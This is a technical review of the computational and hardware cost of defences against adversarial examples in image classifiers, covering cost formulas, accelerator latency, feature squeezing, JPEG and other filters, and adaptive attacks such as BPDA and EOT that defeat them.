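# Computational cost and deployment of non-DNN, DNN-based and hybrid defences against adversarial examples

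## What the three families compute and how their cost is measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer. Most research concerns image classifiers, neural networks that take in the pixels of a picture and return a label such as "stop sign". *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) defines an adversarial example as an altered picture that the network labels differently from the original but a human annotator labels the same. The two pictures must also differ by less than a fixed threshold in the features that the human perceives.

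A classifier for four-pixel images shows how small changes can flip a label. Each pixel has a brightness between 0 and 1. The classifier adds the first and third values, subtracts the second and fourth, and outputs "stop sign" if the result is above zero. For the values 0.6, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.6, the result is 0.2, so the output is "stop sign". An attacker then lowers the first and third pixels by 0.06 and raises the other two by 0.06. Each change lowers the result, which drops by 0.24 to −0.04, and the label flips. With more pixels, each change can be smaller. A 224×224 colour image has 150,528 values, and in a classifier of the same kind, changing each by less than two millionths in the same way would lower the result by the same 0.24.

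Real networks are not simple sums, but an attacker who knows the network can compute its gradient, which measures how much the output changes with each pixel, and use it in place of the plus and minus signs. The standard strong attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes many small steps along the gradient and after each one brings the image back to within a permitted distance of the original.

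Defences against adversarial examples nearly always need extra time, energy, memory or chip area. A data centre can often provide these, but a camera or a phone may not be able to. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 works on the security of models that run on the user's device. In the review, adversarial attacks made up about a third of the attack literature, but none of the defence papers dealt with them.

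### Three kinds of added computation

Many defences leave the attacked network, called the protected model, unchanged and add computation around it. The three families differ in the computation they add.

A non-DNN defence works without adding a deep neural network (DNN), for example by smoothing the image, rounding its brightness values or compressing it. Feature distillation, a method in the survey by Chattopadhyay and colleagues, adjusts the rounding inside JPEG compression to filter out the attacker's changes while keeping the detail that the classifier needs.

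A DNN-based defence runs an additional network. ComDefend, from the same survey, uses one network to compress the image and another to reconstruct it, then passes the reconstruction to the classifier. Other defences in this family train a small network to output either "harmless" or "adversarial".

A hybrid defence combines a neural network with classical machine learning, such as a support vector machine or a random forest. A support vector machine separates two classes by the boundary with the widest possible margin, and a random forest takes a vote among many decision trees. Usually the classical method classifies the network's activations, which are the intermediate values between its layers. The border with the non-DNN family is partly a matter of convention. A support vector machine counts as hybrid if it works on activations, but as non-DNN if it works on statistics of the image itself,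 because it then needs no network.

The division into non-DNN, DNN-based and hybrid defences belongs to computer architecture, where it matters which part of a chip can run a given defence. Hardware for neural networks can easily run a second network, but it may be unable to sort numbers or traverse a decision tree. *DNNGuard*, by Wang, Hou and colleagues, presents a chip design that has to serve all three families, and it starts from the premise that defences need several kinds of computing unit.

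Most surveys classify defences differently. Chattopadhyay and colleagues group them by where they act in the pipeline, with headings such as model modification, re-training and pre-processing. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, separate proactive defences, which act during training, from reactive ones, which act on each input during operation. Even the hardware paper *A Hybrid Sparse-dense Defensive DNN Accelerator Architecture against Adversarial Example Attacks* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) sorts defences by purpose into changed model structures, detection networks and purification networks. None of these categories determines a defence's computational cost. For example, feature distillation and ComDefend are both pre-processing defences, but feature distillation needs a JPEG codec and ComDefend needs two neural networks.

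The distinction between detection and purification applies across the families and matters for deployment. Detection flags an input as adversarial but does not recover the correct label, so the surrounding system needs another response, such as dropping the frame, slowing the car or calling a person. Purification removes the perturbation before classification and always yields a label, though it may be wrong. Detectors also raise false alarms. At 30 images a second, a false-positive rate of 5% (the share of harmless inputs that the detector flags) means 5,400 false alarms an hour, which an operator has to deal with however little computation the detector uses.

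### MACs, processing elements and memory

Almost all the arithmetic in an image classifier consists of one operation, the multiply-accumulate or MAC: multiply an input value by a weight, a number fixed in training, and add the product to a running sum. In a convolutional layer, which slides small filters across the image, the number of MACs is

C_in × C_out × K_h × K_w × H_out × W_out,

that is, input channels times output channels times the height and width of the filter times the height and width of the output. Take ResNet-50, a widely used classifier with 50 layers. Its first layer slides 64 filters of 7×7 over three colour channels and produces an output of 112×112, which makes 118 million MACs. One run of the whole network on one image, a forward pass, takes about 4.1 billion. *Parallax* (2025) gives twice the product above for the same kind of layer, because it counts the multiplication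 and the addition separately, as floating-point operations (FLOPs). Anyone who compares costs across papers has to check for this factor of two first.

An accelerator is a chip, or part of one, that does many MACs at once. Its core is a grid of processing elements, small arithmetic units that in many designs have a little memory of their own. Eyeriss, a research chip described in *Efficient Processing of Deep Neural Networks* (2017), has a 14×12 grid and 108 kilobytes of shared on-chip memory. Le, Le and Vo (2026) report in *A Hardware-Aware Comprehensive Study of Edge Vision Deployment* that the weights of ResNet-50 take up 102 megabytes. Weights of that size don't fit on such a chip, so they are stored in DRAM, the large memory outside it, and the accelerator fetches them piece by piece.

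Fetching data from memory can use more energy than the arithmetic. Every MAC needs three values from memory and writes one back. For AlexNet, an older classifier with 724 million MACs per pass, this means nearly 3 billion DRAM accesses in the worst case. *Efficient Processing of Deep Neural Networks* gives 61 million as the best case, in which the chip stores values nearby and reuses them. On the 65-nanometre chips cited in *Energy-Efficient Supervised Learning with a Binary Stochastic Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2025), one DRAM access uses as much energy as about 200 MACs, and one access to on-chip memory as much as about 6. ResNet-50 has some 25.5 million weights of four bytes each. At that ratio, reading them all once from DRAM would use the energy of 5.1 billion MACs, which is more than the arithmetic of the entire pass. Newer chips and smaller number formats change the ratio, but its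 order of magnitude matters for defences. A defence that runs the protected model on several versions of an image together can use each fetched weight for all of them, whereas an additional network has its own weights, which the chip must also fetch.

### The cost formula and the running example

The overhead of a defence is the cost with the defence divided by the cost without it:

R = (C_pre + m·C_model + C_aux + C_post) / C_model

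C_model is the cost of one forward pass of the protected model, and m is the number of such passes per image. C_pre is the cost of processing the image beforehand, such as by filtering. C_aux is the cost of any additional network or classical model, and C_post is the cost of the final step, such as comparing several outputs or taking a vote. For an undefended classifier, m = 1 and the other three costs are zero, so R = 1×.

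In many defences, a single term accounts for most of the computation. A filter that averages each of the 150,528 values of a colour image with its eight neighbours needs about 1.35 million operations, or 0.03% of a ResNet-50 pass. Randomized smoothing needs far more because it classifies many copies of the image, each with its own random noise, and returns the majority label. With 100 copies, R is 100×, not counting the operations for adding the noise and taking the vote.

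The C terms can stand for MACs, milliseconds or joules, as long as all four use the same unit. The formula does not include memory, which needs its own column. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) reports that detectors built on large pre-trained models add between 3.21 and more than 200 times the parameters of the classifier they guard. Detectors that compare each input with a stored reference set also need extra memory. Storing 1,024 numbers for each of 50,000 reference images takes about 205 megabytes, twice as much as the weights of ResNet-50. Older comparisons seldom give such figures. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021), a review with its own experiments, grades the complexity, storage and delay of its detectors in words such as "small", "middle" and "high".

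Defences can be compared on one scale using the example of a camera that classifies 30 images a second with ResNet-50, each image 224×224 pixels. The classifier alone performs 123 billion MACs a second. If a forward pass takes 10 milliseconds and a single accelerator must finish each frame before the next one arrives 33 milliseconds later, 23 milliseconds remain for the defence. The defended classifier can therefore take at most about 3.3 times as long as the undefended one, which allows at most three forward passes per frame, including the classifier's own. If a defence spends more time on some images than on others, the time limit applies to the slowest frame, while the electricity cost depends on the average time per frame.

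The 10 milliseconds are an assumption, and real devices can be faster or slower. Le and colleagues collected times for ResNet-50 of 28.5 milliseconds on Nvidia's Jetson Nano, 42.2 on Google's Coral USB stick and 0.7 on the Hailo-8 accelerator. On the Jetson Nano, the largest overhead within the limit would shrink to about 1.17×, which is enough for a filter and little more. The Coral stick exceeds the limit even without a defence. On the Hailo-8, even an overhead of 40× would fit.

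### Why equal operation counts give unequal times

Those three devices run the same network with essentially the same number of MACs, and their times differ by a factor of 60. Peak arithmetic speed accounts for only part of the gap. The Hailo-8 can perform 26 trillion operations a second and the Coral stick 4 trillion, a ratio of 6.5. (The 0.7 milliseconds are also simply the inverse of a throughput of 1,372 images a second, and a chip that works on several images at once can take longer over any one of them.)

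*DOSA* (2025), a method for designing accelerators, uses a simple model of latency that shows how memory access can limit speed. For each layer, the computing time is the number of MACs divided by the number of active processing elements, the memory time is the number of accesses divided by the bandwidth, and the latency is the longer of the two. ResNet-50, treated as one big layer on a hypothetical accelerator with 512 processing elements that each do a billion MACs a second, needs 8 milliseconds of arithmetic. Fetching its 102 megabytes of weights at 10 gigabytes a second takes 10.2 milliseconds, so doubling the number of processing elements would not make the chip faster. *Improving inference time in multi-TPU systems with profiled model segmentation* (2025) found that memory was also the limit on Google's Edge TPU, the chip in the Coral stick, for both fully connected and convolutional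 layers. Fully connected layers, which use each weight once per image, ran at a lower rate than convolutional layers, which use each weight many times.

Operation counts are no more reliable as a guide to running time on an ordinary processor. In measurements from *Partitioning for Intrinsic Model Inversion Resistance in Collaborative Inference* (2025), one part of a network needed 4.23 times as many operations as another but took 6.20 times as long.

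The delay a defence adds also depends on whether it can run at the same time as the protected model. Suppose a detector needs half as much computation as the model. On one accelerator the two networks run in turn, and each camera frame takes 15 milliseconds. On two accelerators they run side by side and each frame takes 10, although the energy is still 1.5 times that of the model alone and the hardware costs more. Only some defences can run this way. A detector that works on the raw image can start together with the classifier, which is why *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* credits a detector based on image statistics and a support vector machine with no added delay. A detector that uses activations must wait for the classifier to compute them. Purification must finish before classification begins, so a second accelerator can at best clean the next frame while the first classifies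 the current one. This maintains the frame rate, but purification still delays each result.

Operation counts omit the time spent transferring data. *Convolutions Predictable Offloading to an Accelerator* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the processor core and the accelerator exchange data through DRAM. *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (2026), a survey of models for robots and similar machines, reports that moving high-resolution features between the two can add 4 to 15 milliseconds. A 224×224 image is small and should transfer faster, but a full set of activations may not. On the running example, even a 4-millisecond transfer would give a hybrid defence with a negligible operation count an overhead of 1.4×.

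The accelerator cannot perform some operations. The software sends these to the processor core, and the accelerator sits idle until the result comes back. *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* reports that the developers of one robot model raised its throughput by up to 1.7 times just by removing small operations that had to run on the processor. Operation counts do not capture this delay. For example, the scheme in *Parallax* assigns zero operations to reshaping or transposing data. MAC counts also omit the comparisons in a random forest and the sorting in a median filter. The non-DNN and hybrid families appear to need the least arithmetic but depend most on such operations, so measured time is much more informative for them than an operation count.

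### Adversarial training: paying before deployment

All these costs recur with every image. Adversarial training avoids them by changing the protected model itself. In each training step, an attack first searches the permitted neighbourhood of every training image for the version that the network gets most wrong, and the training algorithm then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on these altered images. In symbols, training looks for the weights θ that minimise

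Σ_i max_{z ∈ B(x_i, ε)} L(f_θ(z), y_i),

where B(x_i, ε) is the set of images within distance ε of the training image x_i, y_i is its label and L measures the error. An attack of ten steps needs ten gradient computations before the ordinary one, so training takes roughly eleven times as long. Afterwards the network has the same size and shape as before. Its overhead at inference is 1×, the camera still needs 10 milliseconds per frame, and no extra hardware comes into play. Tsiatsikas and colleagues cite an earlier survey of microcontrollers that counts adversarial training among the few countermeasures such small devices can afford.

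The weak point is robust accuracy, the share of images that the network still classifies correctly under attack. Arce and colleagues measured it in 2025 on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, using perturbations equivalent to about 0.07 per pixel if spread evenly. Their adversarially trained network classified 87% of clean images correctly, 44% under a one-step attack and 14% under a 50-step PGD attack. The undefended network scored 96%, 32% and 6% on the same three tests.

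These results are poor, probably because half of each training batch was clean and the other half came from a one-step attack. According to Chattopadhyay and colleagues, a network trained on one-step attacks tends to distort its own error surface close to the training images, so that a single step produces only weak perturbations and stronger attacks still succeed. Training against many-step attacks avoids much of this but takes more computation. The 14% therefore applies to one-step training on an easy set of images and is not an estimate for ResNet-50 on photographs. Accuracy rose to 70% under PGD and 97% on clean images when Arce and colleagues made small changes to the recipe, adding random noise to the one-step attacks and varying their objective.

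The same study offers a rare direct comparison between a defence that adds computation in training and one that adds it at inference. Its networks are Bayesian, so training yields a range of plausible weights instead of a single set. The training-stage defence is the varied recipe just described. The inference-stage defence, a relative of purification, works backwards from the image it receives. It pairs each of 100 training images with each of five versions of the network, and for each of the 500 pairs it estimates how likely an attacker would have been to turn that training image into the received one. Its output is the average of the labels predicted for the training images, weighted by these likelihoods.

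| Measurement on MNIST, one Nvidia A100 | Undefended | Defended | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, per batch (training-stage defence) | 2.48 ms | 4.69 ms | 1.9× |
| Inference, per image (inference-stage defence) | 1.60 ms | 2,470 ms | about 1,540× |

One defended image takes as much extra time as about 1,100 batches of defended training. At 30 such digit images a second, a data-centre processor would need 74 seconds to process each second of video. The slowdown depends heavily on input size. On a table of wine measurements with a handful of numbers per row, the same method raised inference time from 0.63 to 3.39 milliseconds, a factor of 5.4. It also has to keep training data in memory. The method reached 81% accuracy under PGD, eleven points more than the training-stage defence, but lost eight points on clean images.

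The value of those eleven points is less clear than their computational cost. Increasing the attack from one step to fifty cut the undefended network's accuracy from 32% to 6%, but cut the inference-stage defence's accuracy only from 83% to 81%. The small drop could reflect real robustness, or the attack could have had no usable gradient to follow.

### Adaptive attacks, BPDA and EOT

An adaptive attack is designed around a defence the attacker knows. If a defence for the four-pixel classifier rounds every brightness value to the nearest multiple of 0.2, the attack with changes of 0.06 fails because rounding restores the original values of 0.6, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.6. Computing a new gradient through the defence doesn't help the attacker either, because a tiny change in a pixel usually leaves its rounded value unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. An evaluator who stopped testing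 here would report perfect protection with almost no added computation.

The standard answer is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real defence in the forward pass but, when computing the gradient, replaces the step that has no useful derivative with a smooth substitute. Rounding returns roughly what it receives, so the substitute can be "output equals input". The gradient then has the same signs as without the defence, and the attacker only needs larger changes. With changes of 0.11, the pixels become 0.49, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.71. The defence rounds them to 0.4, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8, which makes the attack stronger and gives a result of −0.6. The defence only raised the necessary change from just over 0.05 per pixel to just over 0.10.

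Randomness calls for a different technique. If a defence adds noise or drops random parts of the network, each gradient belongs to one random draw and may mislead for the next. Expectation over transformation, or EOT, averages the gradient over many draws, and the attacker follows the average:

gradient ≈ (1/K) Σ_k ∇_x L(f(t_k(x)), y),

where each t_k is one random draw of the defence and K is their number. Researchers used EOT early on to make 3D-printed objects that fool a classifier from many angles. It multiplies the attacker's computing by K, so randomness does make attacks slower. A single camera that must answer within 33 milliseconds pays for its defence on every frame, though, whereas an attacker can spend hours on one image.

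Defences that skipped such tests have a poor record. *Noise Sensitivity-Based Energy Efficient and Robust Adversary Detection in Neural Networks* (2021) recounts how Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner showed that an attacker can evade each of a series of published detectors by targeting it specifically. Defensive distillation, which trains a second network to imitate the soft outputs of a first, adds no computation at inference (1× overhead), and in the original experiments it cut the success rate of attacks on one network from 95% to under 0.5%. Chattopadhyay and colleagues attribute this drop to gradients that shrank by a factor of 10^30, which hid the direction of attack. They add that distilled networks remain vulnerable to black-box attacks, which do not need the network's gradient.

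Without an adaptive test, we therefore don't know how much protection a defence's overhead provides. The overhead may also rise after the test, because a designer whose detector fails against BPDA or EOT usually has to add something, such as a larger network or more passes with different noise, and every addition raises a term in the numerator of R. For the camera, a defence at 1.05× that stops only attackers who don't know about it may be a worse choice than one at 3× that also stops attackers who do.

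## Feature squeezing: cheap image filters and repeated classification

Feature squeezing detects adversarial examples with ordinary image filters. It needs no additional network, so it belongs to the non-DNN family, but it runs the protected model several times on each image. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) observed in *Feature Squeezing* that images contain more detail than a classifier needs, which leaves an attacker plenty of room to hide a perturbation. Filtering out some of this detail should hardly change the classifier's output on a harmless image, so a large change suggests that the image is adversarial.

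### From filtered copies to a score

For colour photographs, the detector makes three filtered copies of the image.

One copy has fewer colours because a filter reduces the brightness levels per colour channel from the usual 256 (8 bits) to 32 (5 bits). It multiplies each value between 0 and 1 by 31, rounds to a whole number and divides by 31 again. Values of 0.600 and 0.604 both become 0.613, so a perturbation of 0.004 disappears.

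Rounding does little against an attacker who changes a few pixels by a large amount, so the detector also uses a median filter, which replaces each value with the median of a 2×2 window. Because four values have no single middle one, the filter takes the larger of the middle two. For example, a window with 0.20, 0.21, 0.22 and 0.95 gives 0.22, which removes the bright outlier.

The last copy comes from a non-local means filter. For each pixel, the filter takes the surrounding 3×3 patch, searches an 11×11 window for similar patches, and averages their centres. Noise tends to cancel out in the average, while edges stay sharp.

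The classifier then processes the original and all three copies. Each pass produces a vector of class probabilities, and the detector measures how far each copy's vector q lies from the original's vector p by the L1 distance:

d(p, q) = Σ_k |p_k − q_k|

The distance is 0 if the vectors are identical and 2 if each puts all its probability on a different class. The detector's score is the largest of the three distances. Here is an invented example with three classes, in which an attacker has turned a stop sign into a speed limit:

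| Version of the image | Stop sign | Speed limit | Other | Distance from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.05 | – |
| 5-bit colour | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Median filter | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 1.30 |
| Non-local means | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 1.00 |

The score is 1.30. Xu and colleagues used a threshold of 1.2128 for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, so the detector would flag this image. Rounding alone would not have flagged it. Because the detector takes the maximum, one effective filter is enough to flag an adversarial image, but the most destructive filter also determines the score of a harmless image.

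To set the threshold, Xu and colleagues ran harmless images through the detector and picked a value that no more than 5% of their scores exceeded. This requires no adversarial examples and hardly any computation.

### Cheap filters, expensive passes

The filters need far less arithmetic than the repeated passes. A 3×3 median filter, slightly larger than the one above, finds the middle of nine numbers for each of the 150,528 values in a 224×224 colour image. A standard method takes 19 compare-and-swap steps per value, or 2.9 million for the whole image. That is 0.07% of the 4.1 billion MACs in a ResNet-50 pass. Rounding takes about three operations per value. Xu and colleagues describe placing one such filter in front of a classifier as "almost cost-free".

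Comparing the original with three filtered copies, however, takes four forward passes, so m = 4 in the cost formula and the overhead is about 4×. *DNNShield* (Samavatian, Majumdar and colleagues, 2022) gives the same figure for both running time and energy. In the running example, four sequential passes take 40 milliseconds but the next frame arrives after 33, so the camera would have to drop to 25 frames a second or fewer.

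Running the four versions as a batch saves a little time because they share each fetched weight. The hypothetical accelerator with 512 processing elements needs 8 milliseconds per pass for arithmetic and 10.2 for fetching the weights, and four separate passes take 40.8 milliseconds. A batch of four takes 32, because arithmetic is now the bottleneck. That fits between two frames, with about one millisecond left for the filters. Four accelerators running in parallel could finish in the time of one pass plus the filtering, but they would need four times the chip area and still use about four times the energy.

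Using fewer filters is a simpler way to save computation. In tests by Xu and colleagues, the 2×2 median filter alone detected 81.6% of successful adversarial examples on ImageNet, compared with 85.9% for all three filters. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32 colour images in ten classes, the figures were 83.6% and 84.5%. Adding the other two filters improves detection only slightly but doubles the number of passes from two to four. With the median filter alone, the camera needs 20 milliseconds for classification and has 13 left for the filter. Using smaller networks for the filtered copies can also save time.

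Combining filters is easier to justify on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Reducing the images to pure black and white caught 90.3% of adversarial examples, the 2×2 median filter caught 86.8%, and the two together caught 98.2% but required three passes through the classifier.

### Other filters and the hardware that runs them

Researchers have tried many other filters as defences. Their costs on a 224×224 image vary enormously, as the following estimates show:

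| Filter | Operations per image | Share of a ResNet-50 pass |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding to fewer colours | 0.45 million | 0.01% |
| 3×3 median | 2.9 million | 0.07% |
| JPEG, transform and rounding only | 4.8 million | 0.12% |
| Non-local means, 11×11 search | 164 million | 4% |
| Total-variation minimisation, 50 iterations | 226 million | 5.5% |
| Image quilting, exhaustive search | 152 billion | 3,700% |

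JPEG compression converts each 8×8 block of the image into a sum of wave patterns and rounds the strength of each pattern. The rounding removes fine detail, often including the perturbation. JPEG then packs the result into a small file, but a defence can skip this step because it loses no information.

The non-local filter compares 121 patches of nine values for every value in the image, so it takes over 50 times as many operations as the median filter. Implementations that reuse sums from overlapping patches need fewer operations.

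Total-variation minimisation looks for the smoothest image that still resembles the original. Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, randomly dropped half of the pixels and then solved

minimise over z: ‖M ⊙ (z − x)‖ + λ · TV(z),

where x is the received image, M is 1 for the pixels they kept and 0 for the rest, and TV(z) adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. An iterative solver has to do this afresh for every image, and the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) names the slower inference as a drawback of the method. The estimate in the table assumes 30 operations per value in each iteration.

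Image quilting, also from Guo and colleagues, rebuilds an image from 5×5 patches taken from clean photographs. Their database held a million patches, about 75 megabytes at one byte per value. Comparing each part of the image with every patch would take as much arithmetic as 37 ResNet-50 passes, so in practice quilting needs an efficient search index.

Measured times differ from these estimates. *Shield* (2018), a study of JPEG as a defence, timed three filters on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, using a quad-core Intel desktop processor and common Python libraries. JPEG took at most 107 seconds, or 2.1 milliseconds per image. It was at least 14 times faster than the median filter and 22 times faster than total-variation denoising, so these took roughly 30 and 47 milliseconds per image. By operation count, the median filter should have been the fastest of the three. However, JPEG software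 has been optimised for decades, whereas a general-purpose median filter may sort every window from scratch. At 30 milliseconds per image, a filter that needs only 0.07% of the classifier's arithmetic would take three times as long as the classifier.

The choice of processor can therefore matter more than the choice of filter. Accelerators built for multiply-accumulate operations can handle JPEG's discrete cosine transform, which consists of small matrix products, but many cannot do the sorting used in median smoothing. They are also a poor fit for non-local means, whose weights depend on the image, and for total-variation minimisation, where each iteration depends on the previous one.

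A camera chip usually has other units for filtering images. A digital signal processor (DSP) applies one instruction to many values at once, which suits the median filter because every pixel goes through the same 19 steps. An image signal processor (ISP) turns raw sensor data into a picture and often has noise-reduction circuits. But the ISP normally processes images as they come from the sensor, so an attacker who alters the finished file bypasses it unless the chip can send stored images through the ISP again.

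Many chips also have dedicated circuits for image and video compression. *Shield* reports that JPEG ran up to 24 times faster on Intel's Quick Sync Video, a unit for encoding and decoding video, than in the software versions. At that speed, JPEG would take about 0.1 milliseconds per image. Even a slower filter need not reduce the frame rate if it runs on the CPU or DSP in parallel with the accelerator.

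### Purification in one pass, detection in two

Purification with a filter needs only one forward pass, because the classifier runs only on the filtered image. With JPEG compression on the CPU, the camera would need about 12 milliseconds per frame, an overhead of 1.2×.

This saving comes with lower accuracy on harmless images. Xu and colleagues tested their filters on ImageNet with MobileNet, a small network for phones. The 2×2 median filter reduced accuracy on harmless images from 69.7% to 65.4%. Non-local means reduced it by the same 4.3 points. Reducing colour to 5 bits lowered it by only 0.3 points, but recovered 31% of the attacked images, compared with 68% for the median filter. A detector doesn't change the classifier's answers for harmless images, but it raises false alarms on some of them.

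JPEG compression does better on this trade-off. In *Shield*'s tests, JPEG at quality 80 (out of 100) lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-50 variant on harmless images from 75.6% to 74.2%. Under the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that fools the network, JPEG raised accuracy from 10.3% to 73.9%. The attacker in these tests knew the network but not the filter. Against a multi-step gradient attack with larger changes, accuracy with JPEG reached only 57.9%. This is consistent with *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (2016), which found that compression often reverses small perturbations but fails as they grow.

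Many purification defences add passes to improve these numbers. The full SHIELD system compresses different regions of the image at random quality levels and takes a vote among four networks, each retrained on JPEG images of a different quality. It reached 65.6% accuracy against the multi-step attack, but it requires four passes and storage for four sets of weights. Adding more votes helped little against a one-step attack, where accuracy was 60.1% with 64 votes and 59.3% with SHIELD's four.

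Guo and colleagues averaged the predictions for 30 random crops of each image, which would take the camera 300 milliseconds. Cropping was their best defence for a network trained on ordinary images. The network classified 40 to 60% of attacked images correctly with cropping, compared with 30 to 40% with total-variation minimisation or quilting.

VisionGuard, a detector by Kantaros, Carpenter and colleagues (2020), makes do with two passes. It classifies the original image and a JPEG copy at quality 92 and compares the outputs by the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

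D(p‖q) = Σ_k p_k · ln(p_k / q_k).

The result depends on the order of p and q, so VisionGuard calculates both and uses the smaller. For the original and the median-filtered copy in the stop-sign example, the two values are 1.03 and 1.22, so the score would be 1.03. In the running example, two passes and a software JPEG take about 22 milliseconds, which fits between frames. Kantaros and colleagues measured 80 milliseconds per ImageNet image, which is too slow for 30 frames a second. Whether the detector is practical therefore again depends on the speed of the software and hardware.

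With ResNet-50 on ImageNet, VisionGuard achieved an area under the curve (AUC) between 85.6% and 99.8%, depending on the attack. AUC is the probability that a random adversarial image scores higher than a random harmless one, so guessing gives 50%. VisionGuard stores nothing, whereas a detector that compares each image with stored activations for the training set needed 4.8 gigabytes and 36 hours of preparation for ImageNet and did no better than guessing.

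### Detection rates against an unsuspecting attacker

Xu and colleagues tested feature squeezing against up to eleven attacks, none of which took the detector into account:

| Dataset | Filters | Passes | Threshold | Successful attacks detected | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1-bit, median | 3 | 0.0029 | 98.2% | 4.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5-bit, median, non-local | 4 | 1.1402 | 84.5% | 4.9% |
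| ImageNet | 5-bit, median, non-local | 4 | 1.2128 | 85.9% | 8.3% |

At the ImageNet false-positive rate, the camera would raise about 9,000 false alarms an hour. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more attacks. When Xu and colleagues lowered the false-positive rate on CIFAR-10 to 1.3%, the detector caught only 62% of successful attacks.

Detection rates also differ widely between attacks, which the averages don't show. On ImageNet, the detector found 98% or more of the examples from several elaborate attacks that need minutes per image, but only 43% of those from the fast gradient sign method, a single-step attack that needs 0.02 seconds. On CIFAR-10, it found 21% of the fast gradient sign examples. Xu and colleagues suspect that this attack evades detection more often because it makes larger changes than the elaborate ones, and the filters work best on small changes.

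### Attacks that take the filters into account

The detector flags an image when the network's predictions for the original and its filtered copies disagree. An attacker can avoid this by pushing the image so far into the wrong class that the filtered copies are placed in that class too. Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, did this without modelling the filters. They used standard attacks with a confidence setting, which determines how far the wrong class must lead all others. At a setting of 10, the value used in the original experiments, one of these attacks evaded the three-filter CIFAR-10 detector on 46% of images. It succeeded on 94% at a setting of 50 and on all of them at 70. On MNIST, its success rate rose from 24% at a setting of 10 to 97% at 40. Samavatian and colleagues also found feature squeezing inadequate against high-confidence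 examples on larger networks.

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked the detector directly. They searched for a small perturbation by running each candidate image through two copies of the classifier, one with the median filter in front and one without, and following the gradients of both. Rounding has no useful gradient, so they left it out of the gradient calculation, but they kept only candidates that passed the complete detector. They also restarted the search from several random points.

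The attack succeeded on every MNIST and CIFAR-10 image tested. On CIFAR-10, against a detector with rounding and a median filter, the average perturbation was equivalent to changing every value in the image by 0.011, compared with 0.004 for an undefended network. A higher detector score indicates a more suspicious image, and these adversarial images averaged 0.168, below the 0.225 average for the unaltered originals.

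Xu and colleagues replied with tests on their own MNIST classifier, where the threshold was 0.0029 instead of He and colleagues' 0.3076. The same attack succeeded on 68% of images, or on 24% if it had to produce the least likely class. The attack took about 20 seconds per image, some 60 times as long as the ordinary version. They also objected that many of the altered digits looked obviously wrong. With a limit of 0.3 on the change to any pixel, the success rate fell to 1% or less.

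The objection about visible changes is fair for MNIST, but MNIST is the easiest case for the defence. Its digits are nearly black and white, so harsh rounding barely affects them and the detection threshold can be tiny. The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet detectors have thresholds above 1.1 out of a maximum of 2, which gives an attacker far more room to avoid detection. Xu and colleagues did not run the adaptive attack on either detector because they had no version of the non-local filter that worked with the attack software.

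They also responded by choosing the filter's cutoff between black and white at random around 0.5, and the attack's success rate fell from 68% to 17%. An attacker who optimised against three cutoffs at once raised it to 47%, though with larger and more visible changes to the image.

Filters used for purification fared worse. Guo and colleagues had argued that a good filter should be random and hard to differentiate, so they expected total-variation minimisation and quilting to hold up better than JPEG or rounding. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) tested this with BPDA, which gets around missing gradients, and EOT, which gets around randomness. BPDA was enough to break JPEG and rounding, EOT was enough for random cropping, and total-variation minimisation and quilting took both. Under the earlier attacks, the best of these defences had kept over 60% accuracy at the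 smallest perturbation size. Under the new ones, accuracy fell to 0%, and the attacker could choose which wrong label the classifier gave. Filters that needed more computation gave no extra protection here, except possibly quilting with details that the attacker doesn't know.

Defenders have since looked for filters that resist these techniques. *Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques* (2020) proposes filters designed to break BPDA's assumption that a filter's output nearly equals its input, and to give a different output each time for the same image. But the more a filter distorts an image, the harder the image is to classify correctly, and EOT is the standard method for attacking randomized defences.

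Kantaros and colleagues also rely on randomness. They acknowledge that an attacker could add VisionGuard's score to the attack's objective, and suggest varying the JPEG quality or the type of filter. In a preliminary test, AUC fell by only 2 to 5% when the attacker's estimate of the score was far from the true value. The test gives little evidence of how well the defence would work against an attacker who averages over the possible settings. They add that an attack takes more than 16 seconds per ImageNet image, which makes it hard to use on live video. That delay would not stop an attacker who prepares an image in advance.

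### A test from 2026

*GateDrain* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) tested filters in a system that divides the work between a small device and the cloud. The device classifies each image with a small network in 1.3 milliseconds. If the prediction is too uncertain, the device sends the image to a larger network in the cloud, which takes 27.4 milliseconds. The attacker tries to overload the cloud by making the small network's predictions uncertain. Without an attack, 46.3% of the 1,000 test images went to the cloud. The attack raised this to 99.9% by changing each pixel by at most 8/255.

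Gu and colleagues put twelve filter settings in front of the small network, including JPEG at three quality levels, rounding to 7, 6 or 5 bits, a 3×3 median filter, and rounding combined with the median. They applied each filter in a single pass, without the output comparison that feature squeezing uses to detect adversarial examples. Against an attacker who didn't know about the filter, JPEG at quality 50 worked best, but 85.6% of images still went to the cloud. With rounding plus the median filter, more than 90% did. When the attack included the filter, using BPDA or EOT, at least 99.8% went to the cloud in all twelve settings.

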